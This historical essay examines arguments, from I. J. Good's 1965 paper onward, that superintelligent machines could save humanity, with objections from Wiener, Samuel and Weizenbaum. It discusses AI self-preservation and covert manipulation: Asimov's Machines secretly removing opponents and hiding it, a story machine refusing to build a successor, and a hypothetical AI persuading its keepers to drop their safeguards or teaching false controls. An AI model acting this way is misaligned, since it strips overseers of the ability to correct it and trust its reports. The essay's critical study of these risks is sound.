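# The idea that superintelligent machines could save humanity, 1965–2000

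## What it means for machines to save humanity

Between the 1960s and 2000, a small number of scientists and writers, most of them working in the United States, argued that humanity needs machines more intelligent than itself to survive or live well. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, stated the idea most bluntly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

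The sentence is odd in its setting. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and in the same paper he expects such machines to design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Most people would consider that a threat to the species. Under Good's proviso, people would also have to learn from the machine that saves them how to control it. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in the full wording that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

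Later writers who quote him tend to leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a Californian institute that worries about this kind of machine, quotes the famous passage but puts a full stop just before the proviso. These omissions leave a forecast about machines without the claim that they would save anybody.

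### Four forms of the rescue claim

The rescue claim holds that humanity, or whatever humanity values, will probably be lost or badly off unless people build machines more intelligent than themselves. Writers have meant at least four things by it.

In the most modest version of the idea, machines solve problems that people cannot. Good's own example, quoted by Roanoke College, was that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions". They would help people as they are now, under their own institutions, to overcome the limited understanding that leaves them with wars they cannot stop and economies they cannot run. People would still decide what to do with the machines' advice. One weakness is that people who could not find an answer may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

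Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered larger dangers in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by lukeprog (2012), he argues that sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth, or the sun will expand, and that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of detecting and dealing with such threats. Machines would make civilisation more robust against these disasters. For example, a robot settlement on another planet would carry on after a plague had emptied this one. Moravec wanted to save "our culture", which for him did not have to include living people, and he concedes in the same passage that intelligent machines threaten our existence.

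Machines might also provide for everyone. Good wrote in 1959 that once machines design better machines, they will take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work. That would free everyone alive from poverty and toil. This version belongs to the "badly off" half of the rescue claim, since it doesn't involve extinction. It also needs the political premise that somebody will arrange for the goods to reach people who own no robots, because those people could go hungry even while robot factories produce plenty.

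In the remaining version, people survive by giving up their bodies and becoming machines. A dying woman, for example, might let surgeons scan her brain so that a program with her memories and temper could continue in a computer. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both offered this hope. It would save individual minds from death and from falling hopelessly behind the machines. Whether it would save the woman depends on whether the program is her or only a very good copy, a question that better scanners will not answer.

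The same future can be a success under one of these versions and a failure under another. Suppose that in a million years machines descended from ours fill the galaxy and know Shakespeare by heart, but no human being is alive. That could count as success under Moravec's argument. It would be a failure for anyone who hoped machines would provide good advice or a comfortable living. For those who hoped to become machines, it would depend on how many of these minds used to be people.

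Anyone arguing that superintelligent machines could save humanity must also show more than that they would be useful. Let *p* be the chance that a catastrophe destroys humanity if nobody builds the machines, *q* the chance that the machines themselves destroy humanity, and *r* the chance that, if they don't, another catastrophe does. Building them improves the odds of survival only if *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* < *p*, which means *q* < (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). If *p* is 20% and *r* is 5%, *q* must be below about 15.8%. Nobody knows these numbers, but Good's opening sentence amounts to a claim that *p* is high, and his proviso is about *q*. A writer has to argue for both points to make the case.

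### The basic concepts

*Superintelligence* is the later and more general word for what Good was describing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general kinds of thinking. The word "many" matters because computers have long beaten everybody at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher who is sceptical of the idea, quotes and questions this definition in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). He adds that speed is not enough either, because very fast calculating machines have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent.

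An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that Good expected once machines could design better machines. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It can therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a still better one. Chalmers adopts this argument in *The Singularity*.

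That gets as far as improvement. An explosion needs something more, since each step might be smaller or harder than the one before. Bostrom later wrote the point as

dI/dt = O/R

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* the effort and skill that go into improving it ("optimization power") and *R* the resistance that the problem puts up ("recalcitrance"). Once the system does its own improving, *O* grows with *I*. Take the simplest case, with *O* proportional to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially; if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, growth is merely linear; if *R* rises faster than that, growth slows down. Wilks calls the equation decorative, and he has a point, since it comes with no way of measuring *O* or *R*. It does at least locate the disagreement. Good's "unquestionably" (his word for how certain the explosion was) assumes that the difficulty of making better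 minds does not climb too steeply, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot establish that.

Chalmers notes that people now often call the explosion "the singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the word popular in this setting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people, and he considered such intelligence the essence of the singularity.

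*Uploading* means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Its advocates propose two main methods. One is to scan the brain finely enough to simulate its cells and their connections. The other is to replace the cells a few at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, so that there is no obvious moment when the old person stops and a new one begins. Both methods depend on the idea that a mind is a pattern of activity that could run on something other than a brain.

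*Molecular nanotechnology* is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which tiny machines place individual molecules and some of the machines can copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s. Such machines might repair a body cell by cell or map a brain for uploading, but self-copying machines that escaped control might be impossible to stop. For that reason, some futurists came to want superintelligence to be developed before nanotechnology.

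*Existential risk* is the newest of these terms. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever escape might, even if it killed few people.

### The background before 1959

Good came to computing through his wartime work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Engineers installed the first of Turing's Bombes there in 1940 and, in 1944, Colossus, which the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* ranks as the world's first large-scale electronic computer. Good belonged to the section that ran Colossus against the German Lorenz cipher. In June 1943 the section was little more than Good, his colleague Donald Michie, two engineers and sixteen members of the women's naval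 service in a small hut. By the end of the war it had ten Colossi and more than three hundred staff. These machines did narrow jobs and were clearly not minds, but they had taken over part of a task that used to need clever people, and Turing and Good were both soon writing about where that might lead.

The idea that machines could make better machines has a separate source. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks put together after the mathematician John von Neumann's death, includes lectures that von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. A machine tool must contain a description of its product as well as the means of following that description, so it is more complicated than the things it makes. Complexity should therefore decrease from maker to product, yet living things have become more complex. Von Neumann proposed a threshold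 to resolve this contradiction. Below some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, an automaton can build only simpler automata. Above it, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

He also worked out how a machine might do this. He imagined it floating among an unlimited supply of a dozen or so kinds of simple part. One unit, A, builds whatever a coded description specifies. Another, B, copies descriptions. A controller, C, has B duplicate the description, has A build the new machine from one copy, and gives the new machine the other. When given a description of A, B and C together, the assembly builds a working duplicate of itself, including the description. If the description also includes another device, D, the new machine has D too, even though its parent did not.

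lukeprog judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That seems fair to the shape of the argument and generous about its content. Von Neumann was discussing "complication", a notion he admitted was vague, and by which he meant roughly how involved a thing's purposeful operations are. His automata need not think, and none of them sets out to design a cleverer successor. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he did want complexity to build up over the generations until it yielded machines that could solve difficult problems. Saving anybody was no part of the argument.

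Saving humanity was not part of Turing's forecast either. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he thought it probable that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler had already proposed in 1863, perhaps not altogether seriously, that people destroy every machine while they could. Turing considered a milder measure, turning off the power at strategic moments, in a 1951 radio talk that Wilks quotes. He thought that even then people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

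Before 1959, machines that take control and do good with it appear in fiction. Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in his collection *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2052. As Deseret News (2026) summarises the premise, supercomputers called the Machines run the global economy and have ended famine, waste and unemployment. War has ended too. The Machines' makers built them in ten steps. Mathematicians spent years calculating one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and continued until no human could check the result.

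Then small problems appear. Steel is in surplus, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain falters. The head of the world government suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike taking orders from a computer. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines are causing the problems themselves. Their governing rule forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let it come to harm. Since losing the Machines would harm humanity most, they are protecting themselves by easing the Society's members out of influential posts, hurting each of them as little as possible. They will not admit this because the knowledge would hurt human pride. When the head of government protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, climate and war had always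 decided.

Asimov's Machines solve problems beyond human ability and provide for everyone, so the story meets two of the four criteria for a rescue. But it contains nothing like Good's proviso. Nobody can correct the Machines, and Calvin concedes that they may be steering the world towards a pastoral or caste-ridden society without telling anyone. In Jack Williamson's earlier novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), a similar instruction has a much worse outcome. Robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere with every part of life and, in lukeprog's summary, lobotomise those who resist. Good knew that fiction writers had explored this subject. Just after the proviso, he remarks that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

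The main works from his paper to the first writing on existential risk are these:

- 1965: Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- 1970: Good, "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers", which calls for an association to study the implications
- 1976: James Albus, *Peoples' Capitalism*, on sharing out the income from robot industry
- 1986: Drexler, *Engines of Creation*, on molecular nanotechnology
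- 1988: Moravec, *Mind Children*
- 1993: Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*
- 1999: Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Moravec, *Robot*
- 2000: Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a computer scientist's case for giving up the most dangerous technologies
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, on designing machines whose goals stay beneficial to people
- 2002: Bostrom, "Existential Risks"
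- 2003: Bostrom, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence"

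## I. J. Good's argument that survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine, 1959–1965

Good was already predicting and worrying about the explosion when he lectured at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good was unenthusiastic about Rosenblatt's work. He credited him with, among other things, choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity, and remarked that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

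Near the end Good asked how much money should be spent on artificial brains, which required him to guess the chances of success. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would make a really useful one within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which gives a range from roughly 1972 to 1989. He hesitated because of the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion. But electronic parts might be a million times as fast within ten years, and engineers could select good designs on purpose, whereas evolution had been wasteful and blind.

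Good thought that once somebody had a good enough machine, at a cost of say $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He promised that nobody would need to work, then wrote that the outcome might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The idea that such machines need human-friendly goals dates to this passage, according to lukeprog's timeline. Good offered no method in the lecture for giving a machine an aim.

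Good expected that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it neared a "critical size", an idea much like von Neumann's threshold. People would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good valued the more modest work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

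These closing pages suggest that the machines could bring about utopia, but not that humanity needs them to survive.

### The steps of the 1965 paper

Good's 1965 paper opens with the survival claim. It grew out of talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He describes the work as speculative and declines to apologise for this, arguing that any new endeavour needs speculation most at the start. Most of the paper is about how brains store and recall meanings. Good argues for building an ultraintelligent machine in the first sentence and a few paragraphs of the second section.

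Good's argument begins with his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which is demanding because it covers every intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every physicist at physics but wrote bad poetry would not qualify. Good expected his machine to be able to write fine prose and poetry at high speed.

To get from this definition to machines that design better machines, Good also had to assume that people designed the first machine, which he presumably thought too obvious to state. If they did, a better designer can improve on their work. The assumption is slightly less secure than it looks, because the machine Good had in mind would owe much of its ability to training rather than to anybody's plan.

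Good considered one objection to this step, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The intelligence explosion could then happen without successor machines, but a machine that refuses an instruction and keeps improving itself is hardly what he meant by docile.

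Good had described a turning point before either the lecture or the paper. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it could do its own programming. His 1965 paper cites that review and the IBM lecture as sources for the idea of an intelligence explosion.

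Good concludes from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention" people need to make. They could go on inventing afterwards, but nothing would depend on it. In the same sentence, he adds the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In his conclusions Good adds a date. He thinks it more probable than not that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century "and that it will be the last invention that man need make". He omits the proviso here, as others later did when quoting him. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds the machine by 2000, and *d* the chance that the machine, if built by then, meets the proviso. Taken literally, the forecast means that *bd* > ½, so *b* and *d* must each be above ½. If Good put *b* at 70%, he was committed to a *d* of more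 than about 71%. Perhaps he did not intend such precision in a summary. But the sentence as written is a confident forecast of the machine's behaviour as well as its arrival, and nobody had built the machine by the end of the century.

### Bowden's objection and the price of the machine

B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good thought the joke showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

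Good agreed with Bowden that a machine of ordinary intellect would cost a fortune and do the work of one employee. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. If so, it would be absurd to stop at the ordinary machine, because nearly all of the value would come from the second half of the spending.

Good gives no calculation to support the word "double". Elsewhere in the section he prices artificial neurons at ten dollars each, which puts the cost of simulating all the neurons of a human brain at about a hundred billion dollars. Doubling the budget would then buy a second brain's worth of neurons. He also cites an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and adds that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If the extra money bought only more neurons, whales would be a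 problem for his claim. Speed would support it better, though Good does not make that argument here. He expected computers to have perhaps a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, and an ordinary mind running a million times as fast would get through a year's thinking in about half a minute. It is open to question whether that would amount to surpassing Einstein or only to doing ordinary thinking faster.

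To estimate the machine's value, Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Because he expected it to give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", he suggested a value of a megakeynes, or a million times Keynes's worth (£10¹⁷). He doubted anyone would put up more than a millikeynes (£100 million) to build it.

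On those values a stake of one millikeynes breaks even at odds of one in a billion, and almost any research programme would look like a bargain. The remark about the sign spoils this. Let *s* be the chance that a finished machine turns out well, *V* its value if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The expected value of having the machine is

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*L*

and if the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, this is positive only when *s* is above one half. Below that, the machine would be a bad buy even if it were free. Good names the bad outcome in the next sentence, where he allows that the human race might become redundant. He doesn't estimate its probability, which is odd for a statistician who spent much of his career on the probabilities of events that have never happened.

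### Why the machine would resemble a brain

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, mainly to handle recall. He estimated that no one can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the early 1960s could already store that many. Finding the right one at the right moment was much harder. The brain does this with billions of neurons working in parallel, each with thousands of connections. Good thought that even a millionfold advantage in speed would probably not make up for a lack of such parallelism. He therefore assumed that the machine would be "ultraparallel", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its artificial neurons, and that it would have the use of a large conventional computer. He acknowledged that more reliable components might make so much parallelism unnecessary.

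Such a machine would learn from reward and punishment, and its teachers would instruct it much as they would a child. The network could pick up meanings during its training, so nobody would have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand.

The design bears on control. Good hoped to explain the machine's behaviour only partly, and he would not guess what principles it might use to design its successors. People who cannot fully explain a machine have good reason to want it to explain itself, as the proviso requires. Good also wrote that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". A deus ex machina was a god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to rescue characters from a hopeless plot.

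### Microbes and men

Good says little about the danger from which ultraintelligent machines would save humanity. He writes that the machines will create social problems but might also be able to solve them, in addition to those "created by microbes and men". The microbes must mean disease. He doesn't specify the problems created by men, and he names no war, weapon or shortage in the introduction, the section on the machine's value or the conclusions.

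The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a little more from Good's 1962 chapter "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". There Good says the machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for problems caused by their own existence. They would cause over-population by eliminating disease, and the low-grade robots they designed would be so efficient that people would lose their jobs.

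These problems are real, but they don't support the claim that survival depends on building ultraintelligent machines. Over-population caused by machine medicine would arise only if the machines were built, so it can't be a reason to build them, though it would be a reason to want good advice once they exist.

Barrat writes that Good felt humanity was beset by the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and he places the paper in the context of the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the fighting in Southeast Asia. He also suggests that Good, who had seen machines help to defeat a mortal threat at Bletchley Park, may have hoped they would do so again. This is a reasonable guess, since Good gave his Los Angeles talk in the month of the missile crisis and recalled in 1998 that he had written the survival sentence during the Cold War. But he had finished his first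 draft seven months before Kennedy's death, and writing the sentence during the Cold War doesn't mean he was writing about it. Good's text neither confirms nor rules out Barrat's list of dangers.

The phrase "surviving indefinitely" can also be read without assuming any particular catastrophe. If humanity runs the same risk *h* of dying out every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which falls towards zero as *T* grows, however small *h* is. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand is less than 0.005%. Humanity would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely only if something kept reducing the risk, and a machine far cleverer than people might do that.

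This argument, which Good does not make himself, would not fully support his claim, because his sentence calls for the *early* construction of the machine. At a risk of one in a thousand a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Anyone who believed that ten more years of research would reduce the danger from the machine by more than that should wait. Building the machine early is the better policy only if the danger it would avert is both large and near. In 1959, Good himself had wanted people to have more time to adapt.

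### The premises of the survival argument

Good never sets the argument out. To get from his remarks to his opening sentence one needs something like the following:

- Humanity faces dangers that will destroy it, fairly soon, unless an ultraintelligent machine removes them.
- Such a machine would be able to find ways of removing them, because what people lack is intelligence.
- People would follow the machine's advice, and in time.
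- The machine would remain under control.
- Somebody can build one early enough.

Good argues at length only that an ultraintelligent machine is feasible. His argument for an intelligence explosion implies that such a machine would lead to as much intelligence as anyone could need, but it does not show that people are in danger because they lack intelligence, or that they would act on what a more intelligent machine told them.

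The boldest of these premises is that the dangers would otherwise be fatal, because it requires that no other remedy would work. In the same section, Good describes one possible alternative. Until the machine exists, the best intellectual work may come from people and computers in very close partnership, as when a mathematician uses the computer as rough paper. Such partnerships might have been enough to deal with microbes, and even with some of the problems people cause. Good treats them as a stage on the way to the machine, and says their achievements by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further work. Humanity survived the twentieth century without an ultraintelligent machine, but this is only weak evidence against the most urgent reading of his claim, since a species can run a large risk for several decades and be lucky.

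*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter aimed at people who would worsen climate change now in order to build a superintelligence that will fix it, challenges the premise about intelligence. It starts from the claim that intelligence is not a single quantity of which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit different lives, and an extra ability can be a burden if it uses up energy or produces more information than the animal has time to sort. Anyone who claims that a more intelligent machine would help therefore has to say what it would be better at and why that would help.

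The chapter's main argument is that intelligence may not be enough to solve problems such as poverty and climate change. These problems are hard partly because many parties, each used to pursuing its own short-term interest, would have to change their behaviour together. A solution must work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time to help. There may be no such solution, in which case no amount of intelligence will find one. A machine that examined every possibility might also take too long, while a more limited machine, built to answer in time, might lack the ability the problem requires.

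Good's phrase about microbes and men usefully separates two kinds of problem. If the machine designed a vaccine, it would not need the microbe's consent, and each country that used the vaccine would benefit even if its neighbour refused. A disarmament treaty designed by the machine could fail because a single government refused it, even if that government understood it perfectly well. The objection therefore leaves much of Good's hope about disease intact and is strongest where Barrat's reading would put the danger, in the rivalry between armed states.

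AI has meanwhile shown how much intelligence can achieve on problems that can be solved without getting people to agree. In 2026, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. A peace plan can't be certified this way, and a government can reject it without finding an error.

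Good's definition contains a possible answer. Persuasion, bargaining and drafting treaties are intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any diplomat at them. It might find terms that suited all the parties, or present them in a way no leader could resist. This is probably the best defence of the idea that people would follow the machine's advice. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* passes over it rather quickly, asking for optimal solutions without considering how a machine might persuade people to accept them.

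This defence makes it harder to assume that the machine can be controlled, because a machine that can talk a hostile government out of its weapons can presumably talk its keepers out of their precautions. Good wanted a machine that makes suggestions, but the more irresistible its suggestions are, the less it matters that people are formally free to decline them. Solving problems raises a similar difficulty. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the chapter argues that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because a machine must be free to set goals and look for information on its own if it is to find what people have missed. It could then set goals that are bad for people. If this is right, making the machine more capable of rescuing humanity also makes it harder to control, and Good cannot simply assume that it will be both capable and controllable.

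His proviso is nearly circular, so it does not remove the difficulty. People are to learn from the machine how to keep it under control, but they can rely on what it tells them only if it is already honest. A dishonest machine would teach controls that do not work, while an honest and obedient one would have less need of them. The proviso makes more sense if the first machine is only slightly more intelligent than its makers. They might then be able to check instructions they could not have devised, and use them on the more powerful machines that followed. That would need the slow transition Good had hoped for in 1959. In the 1965 paper he expects an intelligence explosion instead, and does not say how long the docile stage would last.

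## Early objections and Good's change of mind, 1960–1998

Some of the best objections to Good's plan predate it. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured in Chicago on what might go wrong with machines that learn. The journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Good finished the first draft of his paper on the ultraintelligent machine almost three years later.

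### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as pieces won and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed the record of past games to look for the weights that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. It was still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, but Wiener thought its programmer already no longer had full control of it.

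People who can't follow a machine's reasoning may be unable to stop it in time. Wiener granted that people may sooner or later understand anything they build, but they might do so long after the machine has finished the job. Roughly, an overseer can prevent a disaster only if he can notice that something is wrong, work out why and intervene before the machine causes it. If he needs ten minutes and the machine needs an hour, he has time to stop it, but a machine ten times as fast needs only six minutes. An off switch is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

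Speed would matter less if the machine did what its makers wanted, but Wiener expected it to do what they asked for, which could be horribly different. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man acquires a talisman that grants three wishes and asks it for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes for his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

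Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example is a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably have wiped humanity out. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, not just "a colorful imitation of it". *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, traces the field's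 origins to that warning.

The warning applies to the claim that superintelligent machines could save humanity, because "keep humanity alive" is a short and careless wish, like the wish for £200. A machine could fulfil it by locking a few thousand healthy people in a shelter and never letting them out.

Jack Williamson had already written something close to this in "With Folded Hands" (1947), where robots with the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" lobotomise people who resist. Their inventor built them after a war fought with his own discovery had destroyed his planet. He made it impossible for anyone to tamper with them, to prevent misuse, but this also prevented anyone from correcting his mistake. lukeprog counts the story as an early example of what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its designers never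 intended.

Wiener also doubted that a servant could be both brilliant and obedient. He thought that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman must often have run his master's affairs instead of carrying out his wishes. Good's proviso requires this combination, since the machine must surpass everyone and remain docile. Wiener would not have shared Good's wish to have the machine early, either. He ended his article by rejecting as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

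Wiener returned to these subjects in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about cybernetics and religion that drew on lectures he had given in 1962. He asked whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. The creator may lose such a game, and an inventor who builds a learning checkers machine is a creator in a small way. Wiener thought machines might help people, but in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned that their help would make "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence", and that nobody should expect to lie in a hammock while robot slaves waited on them. Good had promised in 1959 that nobody would need to work, but Wiener expected people to have to work harder than ever at knowing what they wanted. In U.S. News & World Report's interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that computers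 might get the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

This worry reached a wide public. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes a comic poem from 1961 in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, traced the fear back to Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

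Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, defended the comforting belief in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone put into it comes out. He adds that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules.

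Samuel's reply works well against the comparison with slavery, since the Greek philosopher got his way because he had wishes of his own, and Samuel saw no reason to expect any in a computer. It is much weaker against the monkey's paw, where the harm comes from an instruction somebody gave, and against the bottle factory, which also has no will. Samuel also conceded a good deal with his "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can write the rules for deriving them without knowing what they will be. His own program, for example, used a rule he had written to set weights he had not chosen.

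Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Computers had by then done a lot of good and had taken over nothing, which supported Samuel's view. But he also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far less complex than the brain, whereas engineers were now promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. This removed one of Wiener's reasons for being calm, and is hardly evidence that he was wrong to start worrying.

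### Weizenbaum's limits and McCarthy's review

Samuel thought in 1962 that some problems that seemed to need human intelligence should "in all justice" be given to machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to believe that people should handle some such problems themselves, however good the machines became. If he was right, it could be wrong to use a machine even if it had exactly the purpose its makers wanted.

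He reached this view partly through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist, largely by repeating people's statements back to them. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* describes a woman who typed that her boyfriend had made her come there. ELIZA repeated this with the pronouns changed. She soon asked Weizenbaum, who was watching, to leave the room.

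Other reactions also shocked Weizenbaum. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation* quotes him as writing that he had not realised that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

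These anecdotes do not show how many users ELIZA fooled or for how long, but they bear on Good's proviso, which required people to learn from the machine how to control it, and presumably to notice if it was teaching them badly. People who confide in a program that understands nothing seem unlikely to notice bad teaching from a machine that understands more than they do.

Buchanan's review (1976) describes Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. According to the Social Science Research Council's page on the book, Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding, a calculation that people can program, from choosing, which comes from judgment and also takes account of things that are not mathematical, such as emotions. For example, a machine might calculate that sealing off one poor district would save ten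 thousand more lives in an epidemic than any other plan, but whether to do that to the people in the district would still be a choice. Weizenbaum thought that computers should never make important choices of this sort, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quotes his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien where certain human affairs were concerned, because it would get its knowledge from a different experience of the world. Good had wanted to teach his machine much as one teaches a child, but for Weizenbaum this would not give it the experience of a human childhood.

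Weizenbaum was less convincing when he tried to say which projects people should refuse. One of his tests was whether the mere thought of a project ought to disgust every civilised person, and his example was connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, finds this part of the argument weak. Disgust is a poor guide, since many people have felt it about dissecting corpses. Weizenbaum also urged great caution with any project whose side effects would be irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. This is a better test, and few projects would fit it more clearly than an ultraintelligent machine.

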